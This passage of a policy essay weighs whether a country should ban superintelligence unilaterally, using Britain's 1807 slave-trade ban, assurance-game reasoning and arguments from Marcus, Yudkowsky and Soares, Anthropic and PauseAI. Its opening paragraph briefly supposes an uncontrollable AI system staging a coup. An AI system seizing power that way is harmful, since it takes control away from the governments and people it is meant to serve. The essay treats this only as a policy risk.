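Leahy and Alfour still want every country to ban superintelligence itself without waiting for others. A system that nobody can control and that could stage a coup threatens the country that builds it as much as any other. For data centres and other ingredients of superintelligence, they want international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

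In the worked example, a ban on superintelligence alone would delay superintelligence as long as an immediate halt would, if the follower kept its pace. The leader could keep developing and stop just short of the threshold at month 24, and the follower would still cross it at month 33. In the meantime, the leader would have better models for safety research and more to bargain with. But regulators would have to recognise the threshold before a company crossed it, and the follower could keep copying the leader's models for two more years.

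In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposes the bill. He supports a new AI agency and accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but he calls a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He also thinks the bill underestimates how hard it is to measure AI against human ability, which would let authoritarian governments exploit the rules.

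Marcus prefers wording by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, which would let developers build more capable systems only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control them. This gives companies a reason to work on safety, whereas only an act of Congress could lift a permanent ban. But if the United States acted alone, Chinese developers would still be catching up until an American company met the standard, just as they would under a ban.

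The Free Beacon opposes both a ban by one country and a treaty. It notes that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognised five nuclear powers and did not stop four more countries from getting the bomb. It argues that American power did far more than the treaty to limit the spread of the bomb, because most allies went without nuclear weapons when they believed that the United States would defend them.

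*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats nuclear arms control as a success because there has been no large-scale nuclear war in eighty years, and suggests that eighty years without superintelligence might be enough. That reading is fair, as is the view that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons failed four times. But the record is less reassuring for AI, because a country can own nuclear weapons for decades without using them. If building a superintelligence were itself the disaster, a treaty with the same record would have failed completely.

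Anthropic's safety policy makes a similar argument about companies. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It promises to set an example but won't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. The argument has some force, but it also lets Anthropic keep selling its models. Its chief executive, Amodei, takes the same view of countries. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December he supported a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

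### Would the activity shift at all?

All these objections depend on somebody else carrying on, which has hardly happened with some technologies. After the 1970s, regulation helped to make new nuclear power plants uneconomic in the United States, and work on new designs seems to have slowed in other countries. Opposition has prevented most outdoor experiments in cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. When a Chinese scientist edited the genes of human embryos, the Chinese authorities sent him to prison. Industries also tend to cluster in a few places, and a cluster that a government closes down does not simply reappear abroad. Redwood similarly doubts that an American AI company could leave the country.

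These cases offer some reassurance that banned work won't simply move abroad, but they are weaker evidence about how an established rival would respond. No government expected to gain much power from gene-edited babies, but several expected to gain it from nuclear weapons, which spread, though only to a handful of countries. AI looks more like nuclear weapons in this respect, because China has companies a few months behind the leaders and a government that considers AI important.

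### The case for going first

Few campaigners ask the United States to stop without also seeking a pause elsewhere. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on Astral Codex Ten by the blogger Scott Alexander, an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause while a supporter keeps explaining that he wants a mutual one. Alexander challenges critics to name anyone who wants a unilateral pause, and quotes leading advocates who don't. One of them, David Krueger, wants companies to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world.

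Some advocates want a country to begin before the others have agreed. PauseAI (2024), an activist group, wrote that individual countries "can and should" pause now, especially the United States. It added that no one could expect a country to give up its competitive advantage for long unless others joined. The Sanders and Casar bill would not wait for other countries either. In Grabien's *We Should Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pursue International Agreements*, Casar compares the bill's plan for a ban at home and agreements abroad to Cold War agreements. The comparison is loose, because the United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals together rather than one going first.

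Whether going first helps depends on what the other government wants most. If both governments would rather stop together than race, and each continues only because it is afraid to stop alone, one country's ban removes the other's reason to continue. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If each government would rather continue no matter what the other does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a ban by one gives the other the outcome it likes best. Portugal preferred to continue regardless in 1807, because the harm of the slave trade fell on the captives and Portuguese merchants had more business once the British had gone.

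On the If Anyone Builds It site, which accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI is an assurance game for governments that understand the danger. Each would hold back if the others did, because its own leaders would die too. The two say that people who expect countries to cheat are imagining leaders who see a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and they accept that such leaders might gamble. Public statements from Washington and Beijing suggest that both governments are much closer to that view than to Yudkowsky and Soares's.

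Even if each country would rather hold back as long as the other does, it has to know what the other is doing. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. An American ban would give China much of that confidence, since Congress would have to pass it in public and the companies would have to stop selling new models. The United States would have no similar way to see what China's data centres were doing, so the ban would not give it the same confidence about China.

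### What Britain's example was worth

Britain's ban did give it some standing to press others. Every treaty that let its navy stop foreign slavers in peacetime came after 1807, and each gave the other country the same right over British ships. Britain lost little by offering this, because by then few of its ships were carrying captives. It could not have made the same offer while it was still carrying 40,000 captives a year.

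The moral standing Britain gained from the ban achieved little without money, diplomatic recognition or warships, and the ban had not used up any of these. Even after this sacrifice, the French and Americans suspected Britain's motives.

A similar American ban would stop development at home but keep control over chip exports. The United States would give up the threat of pulling further ahead and, in time, its ability to offer China the best models. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual one. An American ban would meet China's objection to permanent second place, but it would weaken the threat unless chip controls stayed in place.

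The timing of a joint freeze could matter as much as its terms. In the worked example, the follower catches up nine months after the leader stops. A freeze before then would keep the follower in second place, while a later one would require it to give up its lead. A deal might be easiest to reach when the two are about level, if both governments had already worked out the inspections. The gap may also be closing without a ban, and Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026) casts doubt on whether a country catching up so quickly would agree to slow down.

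Talks do not require either side to give anything up first. Before the American and Chinese governments met in September, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged them to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of AI development. But governments can also use talks as a reason to delay. If Parliament had waited for France, Spain and Portugal to agree, it might have waited decades.

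Congress could also put a condition or a time limit in the law. A ban that took effect only when China adopted a matching one would require no sacrifice beforehand, but for that reason it would show little commitment. A six-month ban that lapsed unless China joined would be a more convincing offer. If China refused, the leader in the example would lose six of its nine months of lead. The loss could be larger, because staff and investors might leave during the ban, and the companies could not count on restarting at their old pace.
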